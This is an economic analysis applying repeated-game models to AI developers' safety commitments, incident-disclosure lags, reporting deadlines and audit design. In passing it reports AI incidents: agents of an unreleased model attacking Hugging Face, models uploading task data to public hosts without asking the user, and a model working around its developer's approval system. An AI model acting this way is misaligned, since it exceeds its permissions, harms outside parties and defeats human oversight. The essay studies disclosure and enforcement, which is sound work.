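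If the hazard λ is constant above the threshold, pacing together forever is worth 1/(ρ − s(α−β)) per unit of current profit, and racing together forever is worth 1/(ρ + λ − (α−β)). Pacing is therefore worth more when λ exceeds (1−s)(α−β), the extra growth both firms get from racing. If the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

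The lag arises because firms use their AI models internally before releasing them. In the formal model, a new capability becomes public and starts to earn profits and create risk only L years after a firm builds it. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces gains a capability lead of (1−s)L before the rival sees anything. The rival can then race too, but it never closes the gap because both firms are now going at full speed.

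If λ is constant, the secret racer earns

(1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/b, where a = ρ + λ − α + sβ and b = ρ + λ − α + β.

The first term covers the time before the rival reacts, and the second covers the race afterwards, including the profits from a permanent lead. With no lag, the sum is 1/b, the value of an ordinary race. With an infinite lag, it is 1/a, the value of racing against a rival that never notices.

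Fudenberg and Koh's Proposition 4 compares this payoff with the value of pacing and finds three cases:

- If the effective hazard is below (1−s)(α−β), the firms cannot sustain pacing at any lag. Each does better by racing even if the other responds immediately.
- If the effective hazard is at least that high and the hazard always stays below (1−s)α, the firms can sustain pacing up to a critical lag L*. Each paces as long as everything it has seen of its rival fits the agreement, and otherwise races forever.
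- If the effective hazard is at least (1−s)α, the firms can sustain pacing at any lag. Racing alone is then too dangerous to be worthwhile even if the rival never finds out, so the firms need no threat.

The cases leave a gap when the effective hazard is in the middle range but the hazard rises above (1−s)α at greater distances.

To see how long L* might be, take α = 2, β = 1, s = 0.5 and ρ = 3, with time in years and a constant hazard. These values are only illustrative.

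| Hazard λ | Chance of disaster in a year above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 33% | none |
| 0.6 | 45% | 1 month |
| 0.75 | 53% | 3 months |
| 0.9 | 59% | 7 months |
| 1.0 or more | 63% or more | any |

Two firms with these values would race despite a 33 per cent yearly chance of disaster, even with perfect information about each other. They would do so because the only harm they count is their own lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they cared about the wider damage.

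In the third row, a firm that raced in secret for three months would gain a lead worth six weeks of full-speed development. That lead would raise its profits by about 13 per cent for as long as both firms survived. Patience raises L*. With the same hazard of 0.75, L* is five months at ρ = 2 and a little over two months at ρ = 4.

Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag and every level of risk. The risk depends on the more advanced firm, so a firm that slows down while its rival races loses profits without making the world safer. A short lag therefore makes pacing possible but does not make it likely, because each firm still has to expect the other to pace.

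Faster safety progress also favours pacing. It makes racing less dangerous, because the frontier gets less far ahead of the threshold, but it also reduces the growth that firms give up by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that the second effect is at least as strong. However, firms may race even when safety research moves almost as fast as they can develop.

### Stopping before a rival knows

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Anthropic's Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination is so difficult.

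In the model, two firms advance at full speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. Disaster comes from pushing the frontier forward, so the danger ends once both have stopped, and they keep the profits from what they have already built. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and find it best to stop too.

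Now let the news arrive after a random delay, at rate ω, so that the average delay is 1/ω. A firm that stops first pays for it in two ways until the news gets through. Its technology stands still while its rival's improves, and the disaster can still happen because the rival is still racing. When the hazard λ is constant and larger than α, stopping first is better than racing forever only if

ω > ρα/(λ − α + β).

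Here α and β have the same meaning as before, and ρ is the discount rate, which the paper writes as r. Below this threshold, there are equilibria in which the firms stop, but there is also one in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Above it, the firms stop in finite time in every equilibrium, though each would rather stop second and may delay stopping. The expected delay shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/ω as news gets faster.

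In Fudenberg and Koh's example, ρ = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which gives a threshold of 1/15. If the unit of time is a year, the news could take 15 years on average without making an endless race self-enforcing. That figure depends on firms discounting at 10 per cent a year. The tolerable average delay in this example is 1.5/ρ years, so it drops to 18 months at ρ = 1 and six months at ρ = 3. A more dangerous technology (a higher λ) makes cooperation easier by lowering the threshold.

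The threshold assumes that each firm is certain its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival may never stop. They measure trust by ℓ, the odds that the rival is rational. Firms can stop in two ways, and faster news affects these in opposite directions.

A firm can stop first and hope that its rival follows. Faster detection makes this safer because a rational rival reacts sooner. Alternatively, both firms can agree to stop on the same date, but each is then tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other stopped. If confirmation takes years, a firm that waits for it runs the risk of disaster all that time, which discourages waiting. If confirmation takes weeks, waiting adds little risk, so each firm waits for the other and neither stops.

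At odds of 0.09, with the example's other values, the firms can stop together when news is slow. When ω is above about 0.43 (an average delay of a little over two years), waiting for confirmation becomes the better choice, and every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when ω is above about 1.79, which means news takes under seven months on average. Just above that point, two rational firms might still race forever with substantial probability. The upper limit on that probability falls with the square of the odds.

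Odds of 0.09 mean that each firm sees only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh treat this as middling trust because in their example both firms' stopping is worth more than eight times as much as racing, so even a small chance of it is attractive. With a larger ρ, the future benefits of stopping count for less and firms need more trust. If news were instant and ρ were 0.1, a firm would need to see at least about a 5 per cent chance that its rival is rational before it would stop first. With the other values unchanged, this minimum rises to 23 per cent when ρ is 1 and 32 per cent when ρ is 3.

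Faster detection has no such drawback when customers enforce a developer's promises. Before a promise is due, a customer gains nothing by waiting to see whether the developer will keep it, so a shorter lag only makes breaking it less profitable.

### What the racing models leave out

Both papers describe two firms whose signals are late but never wrong, so an honest firm never triggers a race by bad luck. With more firms and noisier signals, the threat of racing forever would be very harmful, for the same reason that punishing a whole industry for one company's incident is.

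*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also assumes that internal models are harmless until release, but a model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. The paper further assumes that a hidden model doesn't speed up research on the next one, although a developer can use an unreleased model this way. If the danger began during internal use, a secret racer would bear some of the risk sooner, which would discourage secret racing. If the hidden model accelerated research, the secret lead would exceed (1−s)L, which would encourage secret racing. The second effect seems more important to me for a developer that expects the risk to fall mostly on others, but nobody has a good estimate of either.

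In *Racing to Ruin* the danger ends when development stops. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where the danger continues, with a permanent chance of collapse that depends on the highest capability reached. Stopping then saves a firm only from further increases in risk. A severe but constant danger can't stop a race, and raising the danger by the same amount at every capability level prolongs it, because firms that already expect to lose everything have little left to protect. They add that if a firm could resume after stopping, the threat to resume might help sustain an early stop or might support a longer race.

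### Waiting until everyone has seen

Members of an audience may learn of the same breach at different times. A customer that leaves as soon as it hears may be acting alone, and the other members might mistake its departure for an unprovoked breach of their own arrangement. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, propose that players wait to respond until everyone has had time to see the signal.

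Suppose that every signal arrives at most K periods late. The players can split the game into K + 1 "threads". With K = 2, the first thread consists of periods 1, 4, 7 and so on, the second of periods 2, 5, 8 and so on, and the third of the remaining periods. What a player does in period 7 depends only on what happened in periods 1 and 4, whose signals have all arrived by then. Each thread is therefore a repeated game without any lag, but its periods are three times as far apart, so players discount at δ³ from one to the next. Sufficiently patient players can sustain any payoff with the lag that they could sustain without it.

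This agrees with the formula for certain detection. If the audience can act L periods after a breach, it needs L threads, each with discount factor δᴸ, and the promise holds when δᴸ is at least g/(1+g).

The same reasoning applies to signals that are both late and noisy. The sustained value v does not depend on the discount factor, so a lag does not reduce it as long as δᴸ is above the lowest δ at which the rule works. An honest developer therefore loses nothing from a moderate delay, but beyond some limit the rule can no longer enforce the promise. The next table gives that limit for signals from earlier sections, using their illustrative values of p and q and a breach gain of 0.5.

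| Bad signal | v | Longest lag at ρ = 1 | Longest lag at ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report on launch day | 0.99 | 12 months | 4 months |
| Publicly reported incident | 0.875 | 3.6 months | 5 weeks |
| Incident with an ignored warning | 0.95 | 10 weeks | 23 days |
| Public accusation by an outside expert | 0.25 | 5 weeks | 12 days |
| Leak or whistleblower's complaint | 0.75 | 3 weeks | 7 days |

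A noisy signal has to arrive much sooner than a certain one. Enforcement through leaks already requires a very patient developer, so it can tolerate little delay. The lag in the table includes the period when the conduct takes place. If p and q describe a quarter, the lag is at least three months. Only the two signals in the top rows would then work at ρ = 1, and only the launch-day report at ρ = 3.

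The threads are a device for a proof, and no real customer would trust a developer in April on its January record while distrusting it in May on its February record. But the audience can still use the underlying idea by agreeing in advance how long to wait and then responding together. The drawback is that everyone has to wait for the slowest member. Suppose customers learn of a breach after one month and governments after six. At ρ = 1 the audience can wait six months for a signal that is certain, but at ρ = 3 it cannot, since the limit is 4.4 months. It would do better if the customers told the governments about the breach.

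Fudenberg and colleagues also study signals that have no maximum delay and may never arrive, so however long the players wait, one of them may still not have received the signal. The researchers show that the result still holds in two settings. In one, there are only two players, and the signals are almost perfectly accurate when they arrive. In the other, any number of players can send each other messages every period, and the messages arrive faster than the signals.

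All of these results assume that a player who receives a signal also learns which period it is about. Without this, the audience would not know which conduct to respond to, or whether new bad news concerned the same breach as earlier news. An incident report that omits when the conduct began is therefore less useful than it appears.

### How long the lags have been

Incidents in 2026 took between ten days and about eleven months to come to light. The table's last two columns show the weight, e^(−ρL), that a developer would give to a punishment beginning on the day of disclosure. In the running example, this weight must be at least 0.33 to deter a breach that the audience is certain to discover. Not every incident was a breach, so the table shows only how well punishment would work at these delays.

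| Incident | Began | Public disclosure | Lag | Weight at ρ = 1 | Weight at ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking test | 25 July | 4 August | 10 days | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | 8 July | 21 July | 13 days | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Anthropic's first three, earliest | April | 30 July | about 3.5 months | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | September | about 8 months | 0.51 | 0.14 |
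| OpenAI models' unauthorised uploads, earliest | October 2025 | 16 September | about 11 months | 0.40 | 0.06 |

A fairly patient developer would still fear punishment after any of these lags, but one with ρ = 3 would hardly care about punishment after the last two. These figures probably understate the typical lag, because they cover only incidents that somebody found and disclosed. The two shortest lags also belong to incidents that reached outsiders' systems and drew attention there or set off ordinary security monitoring.

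The uploads in the last row were among six cases that OpenAI published together. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that models put data and an image from a task on public file-hosting services without asking the user, once in October and once in January, to get citations or image search results. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the six reports cover behaviour that the company had observed in the previous six months. If both accounts are exact, OpenAI did not notice the October upload until March at the earliest.

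Delay can also build up inside a company after someone notices a problem. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 12 May an agent asked other agents for a missing file, leaving the first note on what became their message board. An internal team saw some of this in late May, but what it saw had not reached the leaders who handled the security incident of 5 July, more than five weeks later. OpenAI now has automated alerts that page its staff. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity within 30 minutes unless they can show the alert is false.

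The gap between internal use and release is harder to measure, because developers seldom say when staff began to use a model. California requires developers' transparency reports to include a release date but not the date of first internal use. On 26 August OpenAI described monitoring rules for its Astra-class models, eight days before it released GPT-6 Astra. This suggests a gap of at least eight days, though internal use may have begun much earlier. In a post about models that work for long periods, OpenAI reports that it paused internal deployment of a new model after the model worked around the company's approval system. Staff had therefore used that model long enough for several incidents to occur.

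If a developer never releases a model, the detection lag can be indefinite. OpenAI began training the main model behind the Hugging Face attack in May or June and did not intend to release it. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, rivals would never have seen its capabilities through deployment, and they learned of it because its agents broke into another company.

### Notice periods

Several rules now limit how long a developer may wait before reporting an incident. OpenAI announced its own targets in September 2026, together with the six cases. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks.

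| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's targets | 6 business days for a case ready for disclosure; 12 for a minor investigation; longer for complex cases, generally those involving third parties | The public |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days for a critical safety incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour rule, an appropriate authority such as the police |
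| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | The state |
| EU code of practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |

The California deadlines come from the statute's text as Counsel Stack reproduces it, and the European ones from The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. All are short compared with the limits in the model. Even after a delay of 12 business days, a little over two weeks, a punishment keeps 88 per cent of its weight at ρ = 3.

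But these time limits start late. SB 53 counts from the developer's discovery of the incident, the EU code from when the developer becomes aware of it, and the RAISE Act from when the developer determines that one has occurred. OpenAI's targets can apply only after an employee has flagged a case. None limits the time before discovery, which made up most of the lag in Anthropic's January incident. Cutting California's 15 days to three would remove 12 days from a lag of about eight months.

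A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a careless developer a reason not to look, because a company that never reads its test logs avoids the deadlines it would face if it read them every night. Requiring developers to read their logs within a fixed time would reduce this problem. It would limit the time between a breach and its discovery, and outsiders could check compliance by comparing the two dates.

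Under three of the four rules, reports go to authorities. A government that receives a report within 15 days can act on it, but customers and recruits may hear nothing for months, because their lag lasts until the government releases the information. In the table, only OpenAI's voluntary targets include a promise to publish. Security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can still delay the details, though Fried and Sabin report that the company may issue a first notice before it has finished investigating.

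How a developer classifies an incident can affect the disclosure lag more than any deadline. Before September, OpenAI learned that its agents had filled a dormant wiki with posts. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI classified this as research rather than security because it had historically treated misalignment as a research question to cover in publications such as system cards. The Hugging Face attack went through the security process, and OpenAI disclosed it a day after making the connection. OpenAI has signed the EU code, but The Next Web points out that the wiki episode fits none of the code's categories cleanly. The September framework is meant for such cases. OpenAI says it favours disclosure even when an incident's importance is uncertain, and that employees who are overruled can appeal to senior leaders. It still decides which track a case belongs on, and the slowest track has no fixed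 deadline.

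## How often safety reports should come out

Reporting deadlines are based on the assumption that faster news makes promises easier to enforce, which is true when the news is certain. When the news is noisy, an audience that judges every signal as it arrives punishes honest developers more often than it needs to. It can sometimes do better by waiting and judging several periods together.

The distinction that Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce drew between greater patience, shorter periods and faster reports explains why. Greater patience leaves the sustained value v where it was. Shorter periods let the developer reconsider its conduct more often, which reduces both the gain from a breach and what the audience can learn about it. Faster reports prevent the audience from judging several periods as a group. (Fudenberg and Koh's racing firms show a separate cost of fast news, which arises when rivals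 wait for confirmation that the other has stopped.)

### Judging several periods at once

With the illustrative values p = 0.1, q = 0.5 and g = 0.5, an audience that judges every period sustains a v of 0.875. Suppose instead the audience hears nothing for T periods, then sees all T signals together and punishes only if every one is bad.

An honest developer gets T bad signals with probability pᵀ. A breach in one period raises this to qpᵀ⁻¹, an increase of (q−p)pᵀ⁻¹. To cancel the gain g, the punishment must cost the developer g/((q−p)pᵀ⁻¹). An honest developer therefore expects to lose

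pᵀ · g/((q−p)pᵀ⁻¹) = gp/(q−p) = g/(LR−1) = 0.125

in each block of T periods. It used to lose that much in every single period. For a very patient developer, the average loss is divided by T:

v = 1 − g/(T(LR−1)).

With discounting, the sum 1 + δ + … + δᵀ⁻¹ replaces T, which makes the loss slightly larger.

The loss shrinks because the same threat of punishment now deters the developer from shirking in all T periods. In each period, the developer has to allow for the possibility that all its other signals will be bad, in which case that period's signal decides whether it keeps the audience's trust. But the audience punishes so rarely that each punishment must be enormous. In the last column of the table, a period is a quarter of a year.

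| Periods judged together | Audience punishes after | Cost of punishment, in periods of business | v for a very patient developer | Lowest δ | Highest yearly discount rate ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a bad signal | 1.25 | 0.875 | 0.59 | 2.1 |
| 2 | two bad signals | 12.5 | 0.94 | 0.935 | 0.27 |
| 3 | three bad signals | 125 | 0.96 | 0.993 | 0.03 |
| 3 | two or three bad signals | 6.9 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.41 |

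The third row is useless in practice. It works only if the developer discounts the future at no more than 3 per cent a year, and interest alone probably exceeds that. The milder rule in the last row achieves almost all of the benefit and works for a developer with a ρ of up to 0.41. Even so, judging three quarters together works only for fairly patient developers. A developer that expects to be beyond anyone's reach within a year or two will respond only to the rule in the top row.

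A developer loses by breaking its promise in every period of the block, even though it faces only one punishment. In a two-period block, breaching twice gains 1 but raises the chance of two bad signals from 1 to 25 per cent, which brings an average loss of 3 from punishment. In a three-period block under the harsh rule, three breaches gain 1.5 and bring an average loss of 15.5 from punishment. Each further breach multiplies the chance of punishment by five but adds only 0.5 to the gain.

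### What the developer must not learn

These results hold only if the developer doesn't see the signals before the block ends. Suppose it sees a good signal after the first period of a two-period block. The audience will not punish it whatever happens next, so it breaks its promise in the second period. It still keeps its promise in the first period, because it wants the good signal. But a good signal comes nine times out of ten, so the developer breaks its promise in 45 per cent of all periods. In a three-period block under the harsh rule, the figure is 63 per cent.

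Cartels have the same problem, as Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007). If two firms agree to judge prices over two periods, each can safely produce more after a high first price and will cut back after a low one to avoid a price war. Each firm also expects its rival to share the cost of cutting back, which tempts both to overproduce from the start.

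A signal is therefore suitable for delayed judgement only if someone other than the developer collects it and keeps it secret until the judgement is made. A government laboratory could test a released model every month and withhold the results until the end of the quarter. Outside testers could try to get around a chatbot's safeguards from ordinary-looking accounts. Auditors could wait until the quarter ends to choose which weeks of the developer's logs to read. The developer would have the logs but could not know how the auditors would score them.

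Delaying reports of a developer's own incidents would only keep the news from everyone else, because the developer usually hears about them first. Sannikov and Skrzypacz note that when all firms can see the price, the most efficient symmetric arrangement does not pool past periods. An audience should likewise respond to each disclosed incident on its merits, after an investigation, rather than save incidents up for a yearly tally.

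### Incidents, passed audits and running scores

How often an audience should judge a developer also depends on how the news arrives. Some news comes as separate events, and carelessness makes bad events, such as incidents, more frequent and good ones, such as passed audits, rarer. Other news comes as a running score, such as a daily measure of how easily testers can trick a model, which drifts up and down without sudden events.

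The next table compares the three, using illustrative numbers. A careful developer has 0.2 incidents a year and a careless one has 1. Outside auditors announce passes at random times, on average five a year for a careful developer and one for a careless one. Carelessness lowers the yearly average of the running score by two standard deviations. The developer has a ρ of 0.3 and decides at the start of each interval how careful to be. At the end, the audience reacts to any incident, the absence of a pass, or a score below the best available cutoff.

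| Audience judges every | v from incidents | v from passed audits | v from a running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| Quarter | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Month | 0.87 | none | 0.87 |
| Week | 0.87 | none | 0.58 |
| Day | 0.87 | none | none |

Quick reactions to incidents do no harm. A shorter interval lowers the chance of an incident in about the same proportion for careful and careless developers, so the likelihood ratio stays near 5. (The yearly figure is lower because the rule counts two incidents in a year as one.)

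Reacting quickly to a lack of good news is a mistake. Hardly any developer passes an audit on a given day, so a day without a pass is almost no evidence about a developer's conduct. At these rates, if the interval is shorter than about five weeks, the likelihood ratio of "no pass" drops below 1.5 and no threat can enforce the promise. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce similarly found that when players act very frequently, bad-news signals can support limited cooperation, while good-news signals can support none in symmetric equilibria.

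The yearly figure makes audits look better than they are, because it assumes that a developer is careful or careless for the whole year. If the developer could cut corners for a single month, deterring it would lower v from 0.99 to 0.89 and would take a punishment worth about 16 years of business. A developer with a ρ of 0.3 values its whole future at only about three years of business. Audits that only record a pass at some point in the year are therefore a poor defence against a short lapse before a launch. Auditors would have to examine the weeks around the launch.

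### Too many chances to react

Sannikov and Skrzypacz studied the running score case. In their model, two firms sell the same product, and each sees only a noisy market price that depends on their combined output. The firms can change output and respond to prices at intervals of length Δ. As Δ shrinks towards zero, the best profit they can sustain falls to what they would earn without an agreement.

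Shorter intervals reduce what a firm can gain by cheating before the others respond. But they do more harm than good, because the price over a short interval is mostly noise and the firms must start price wars on weak evidence. The gain from cheating shrinks in proportion to the interval's length, but the chance of a false alarm in each interval shrinks only roughly in proportion to the square root of that length. If the firms make their intervals a quarter as long, false alarms per interval fall by about half, and false alarms per year nearly double.

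The same thing happens to the developer in the table. An audience that judges the score once a quarter falsely punishes an honest developer about 0.014 times a year. If it judges the score weekly, the rate rises to 0.22 times a year, and each punishment has to be permanent to deter a breach at all.

This happens even when the information looks good. Sannikov and Skrzypacz give an example in which anyone could easily tell from the price level whether the firms were colluding, and collusion still fails when the firms can react fast enough. Very long intervals are also bad because a cheater then profits for a long time. The best interval is therefore in between.

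The lysine cartel, which sold an amino acid, seems to have found this out by trial and error. Its members first agreed on a target price. When prices fell, the European members blamed the American firm ADM, which was overproducing but replied that "one can point a lot of fingers". The cartel then had its trade association collect each company's output every month, and a company that had sold too much had to buy lysine from those that had sold too little. The monthly figures smoothed out the noise and showed which company had sold too much.

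Sannikov and Skrzypacz's result holds only when news arrives continuously without sudden events, reactions are quick, and signals don't show who cheated. Most news about AI developers fails at least one of these conditions. Security incidents are sudden, and many signals name a particular company, so business can move from a suspect developer to its rivals. The result is a better guide to how the public might treat the industry as a whole, because confidence in AI companies rises and falls with everyone's conduct. It is also a reason not to read too much into daily leaderboards. If a developer published every trivial anomaly within hours, incident news would start to resemble a running score, and the harm would come from daily reactions to the news, not from publishing it.

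### Testing continuously or in batches

Statistical tools for pooling evidence include the continuous test and the batch test in *Test-then-Punish*, by Capitaine and colleagues. In the continuous test, the players keep a score of how badly a player's record fits what that player promised, update it after each round, and punish once it passes a limit.

In a simplified version of the test for the running example, the audience knows that p = 0.1 and q = 0.5. The number starts at 1, each bad signal multiplies it by 5, and each good signal multiplies it by 0.56. If the audience punishes when the number reaches 20, an honest developer has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever being punished. A developer that is careless in every period reaches 20 after about seven periods on average. But a good record delays punishment, because ten good signals in a row bring the number down to 0.003. A developer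 that is careless from then on takes more than 18 periods on average to reach 20.

The batch test removes this credit because the players judge each block of rounds separately and forget it if it passes. But every block brings a new chance of error. If an honest player has a 5 per cent chance of failing each block, it will more likely than not have been falsely punished after 14 blocks. The test also lets players cheat a little within its tolerance, so the equilibrium is only approximate.

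Each batch must contain enough signals to tell careful conduct from careless conduct. For two players with two options each, the paper's formula requires 64 rounds per batch to tell a 10 per cent frequency from a 50 per cent one with at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. That would take 16 years with quarterly signals, but less than three days with hourly automated tests. The formula is cautious, and smaller batches can also be informative. If the audience in the running example looked at ten signals and punished after four or more bad ones, an honest developer would fail 1.3 per cent of the time and a consistently careless one 83 per cent. Ten quarters is still a long wait, so batch testing suits signals that outsiders can generate in bulk, such as attempts to get past a model's safeguards.

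### Periodic reports in law and policy

California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets several periodic reporting duties. One requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates to the office in writing. Developers file the summaries confidentially through a portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

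The developer writes these summaries and knows everything in them, so the three-month interval has none of the advantages of a sealed test and only delays enforcement. There may be other reasons for the interval, since good assessments take time. When Anthropic lengthened its evaluation interval from three months to six in 2024, it said it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. If a longer interval makes each test more informative, it raises the likelihood ratio, which can easily be worth a few months' delay. But a developer could send the state a summary of finished tests at once.

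The office itself must also produce a yearly report, starting in January 2027, on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, with the information anonymised and combined. Johnson (2025), a reporter for CalMatters, notes that the public won't learn which models were involved. Like the lysine cartel's target price, the report will give only an industry-wide signal, in this case once a year. Customers who read that there were, say, nine serious incidents can't tell which developer to leave, so they can only respond to the industry as a whole. With five developers, that sort of threat sustained a v of just 0.31 in the running example. The report could still help outsiders estimate how often careful developers have incidents. Nobody outside the companies has a good estimate now, and a few years of totals would at least put an upper limit on p.

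Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, giving an overall assessment of its models and the protections around them. System cards come out with each model, but the pace of releases doesn't affect how often Risk Reports appear. Each report describes the situation as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication.

A snapshot on a date the developer chooses is weaker evidence than a record of the whole period, because a lapse in March may be over by the coverage date in May. Anthropic partly makes up for this, since its reports must also discuss noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous report, including temporary ones, and decisions to use risky models internally between reports. But Anthropic decides which departures are noteworthy.

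Outside reviewers can check some of this, but they add a delay. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August describes in detail how the company monitors internal use and has a section on the risk that AI will automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November. METR, which had access to a private version of the report and other unpublished data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

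The public therefore learned of this disagreement 16 weeks after the date it concerned. A punishment that began then would keep 73 per cent of its weight at ρ = 1 and 40 per cent at ρ = 3. That delay is tolerable for a clear breach but too long for most noisy signals. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, so it must have had a chance to see the findings before the public did. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made. Anthropic's early access does no harm if the review covers only past conduct. It would matter if METR kept a running score across several reviews, because Anthropic would then know how close it was to being punished.

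The yearly outside review of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures is the closest thing in the policy to a sealed, delayed judgement, because Anthropic can't be sure during the year what the reviewer will find. However, the review covers procedures, not results, and the clause that sets it up contains no promise to publish the findings.

### Warnings and verdicts

People can die when safety information comes late. If an outside tester finds in January that a model's safeguards against biological weapons have failed, it would be indefensible to withhold the finding until June so that the audience can judge the developer more efficiently.

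The tester can immediately warn the people who can fix a flaw or protect themselves from it, and hold back its verdict on whether the developer kept its promise. The warning would describe the flaw and the remedy, and the later verdict would cover the whole block of tests, including those that found nothing alarming. Some existing rules already separate prompt notices from regular reports. SB 53 requires notice within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while the state's overall account comes once a year. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, without waiting for the next Risk Report.

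Warnings leak some information to the developer. If the tester always gives a warning after a bad result, silence means the result was good, and the developer can safely cut corners for the rest of the block. The damage grows with the share of bad results that are urgent. In the two-period example, suppose one bad result in five is urgent, and the tester reports those immediately and seals the rest. A developer that hears nothing is slightly more confident that its first signal was good, so the threatened punishment has to grow, and v falls from 0.94 to 0.92. If half of the bad results are urgent, v falls to 0.88, and the audience might as well judge every period separately.

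Sealed verdicts therefore work best for promises whose breaches are seldom dangerous on the day they happen, such as keeping complete logs or running the promised number of tests. Almost any failure to keep biological safeguards working is urgent, so the tester should report it immediately, and the audience has to accept the v of 0.875 that comes with judging each period separately.

Customers may also treat a warning as a verdict. A company that hears of a flaw in a model may stop using it out of caution, so the developer loses the business even if it kept its promises. The audience can limit this by treating the warning as a reason to patch or pause, and by waiting for the verdict before deciding on long-term contracts.

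## Private signals held by evaluators, governments and employees

A sealed verdict works because it eventually becomes public, but much of what employees, evaluators and officials know about developers' conduct never does. Punishment is harder to organise around these private signals than around equally accurate public ones.

### Two customers who cannot compare notes

Suppose a developer sells half of its output to banks and half to hospitals, and each group runs its own private tests. As before, the illustrative chance of a bad result is 0.1 when the developer keeps its promise and 0.5 when it breaks it. Given the developer's conduct, the two groups' results are independent. A group gains 1 per period from a careful developer's models, loses 2 from a careless one's, and gets 0 if it leaves. If either group leaves, the developer can no longer afford its precautions and drops them.

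The threat would work if the results were public. After a bad result, the banks would expect the hospitals to leave. The banks would lose 2 by staying with a developer about to drop its precautions, so they would leave too, and the hospitals would reason the same way.

Suppose the results are private and the banks get a bad one. If the arrangement is working, the developer kept its promise and the banks were unlucky. The hospitals then have only a 10 per cent chance of a bad result, so they will probably stay. If the banks stay too, they can expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, more than the 0 they get by leaving. Both groups therefore ignore bad results. The developer can work this out too, so it breaks its promise.

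The firms in Green and Porter's cartel also knew that nobody had cheated, but each joined the price war because it knew the others would. The banks don't know whether others will join them. More accurate tests make this problem worse, because with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent the banks would be almost certain that the hospitals had seen nothing wrong.

The banks would leave only if they thought the hospitals had more than a one-third chance of leaving. A bad result would convince them of this only if the developer broke its promise in more than about one period in five, because otherwise a bad result would be weak evidence that the hospitals had seen one too. Few people would accept violations that frequent to make enforcement work.

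### Announcing private results

The players could address this by telling each other what they saw. If both groups announce their results every period and suspend the developer only when both results are bad, an honest developer is suspended with probability 0.01 and one that breaks its promise with probability 0.25, a likelihood ratio of 25. The sustained value v is then 0.98, compared with 0.875 for a single public result. Two private signals can therefore be worth more than one public signal if everybody reports them honestly.

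Banks that had a bad result would rather announce a good one. They know that the developer kept its promise, and if they and the hospitals announce bad results, both groups lose a product they like.

Olivier Compte's *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (1998) and Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima's *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (1998) solve this by making each player's future payoff depend only on what the others announce, so no player has a reason to lie. If there are three or more players and the signals distinguish one player's cheating from another's, patient players can again reach any outcome that the folk theorem allows. Compte also showed that players can do better by holding back their observations and announcing several periods together, much as a tester does with sealed results.

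An outside evaluator comes close to this ideal if it has no product or money at stake in the result and does not depend on the developer's goodwill for access.

Announcements can also pass through other people before they reach the whole audience. In Benso's *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025), players in a network see only their neighbours' moves, can talk only to those neighbours, and may lie. A player might accuse an innocent neighbour to collect the reward that follows a punishment. Players can attach random numbers to their messages and repeat what they have heard, which eventually exposes false messages. Benso proves that patient players can sustain every outcome covered by the folk theorem if the network stays connected after the removal of any one player. Renault and Tomala had shown earlier that the theorem can fail without this condition.

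If the public learns about a developer's internal records only through one evaluator, that evaluator's mistakes and omissions go unchallenged. A government tester or a protected employee with access to the same facts would give the public a second source.

### Cartels that reported their own sales

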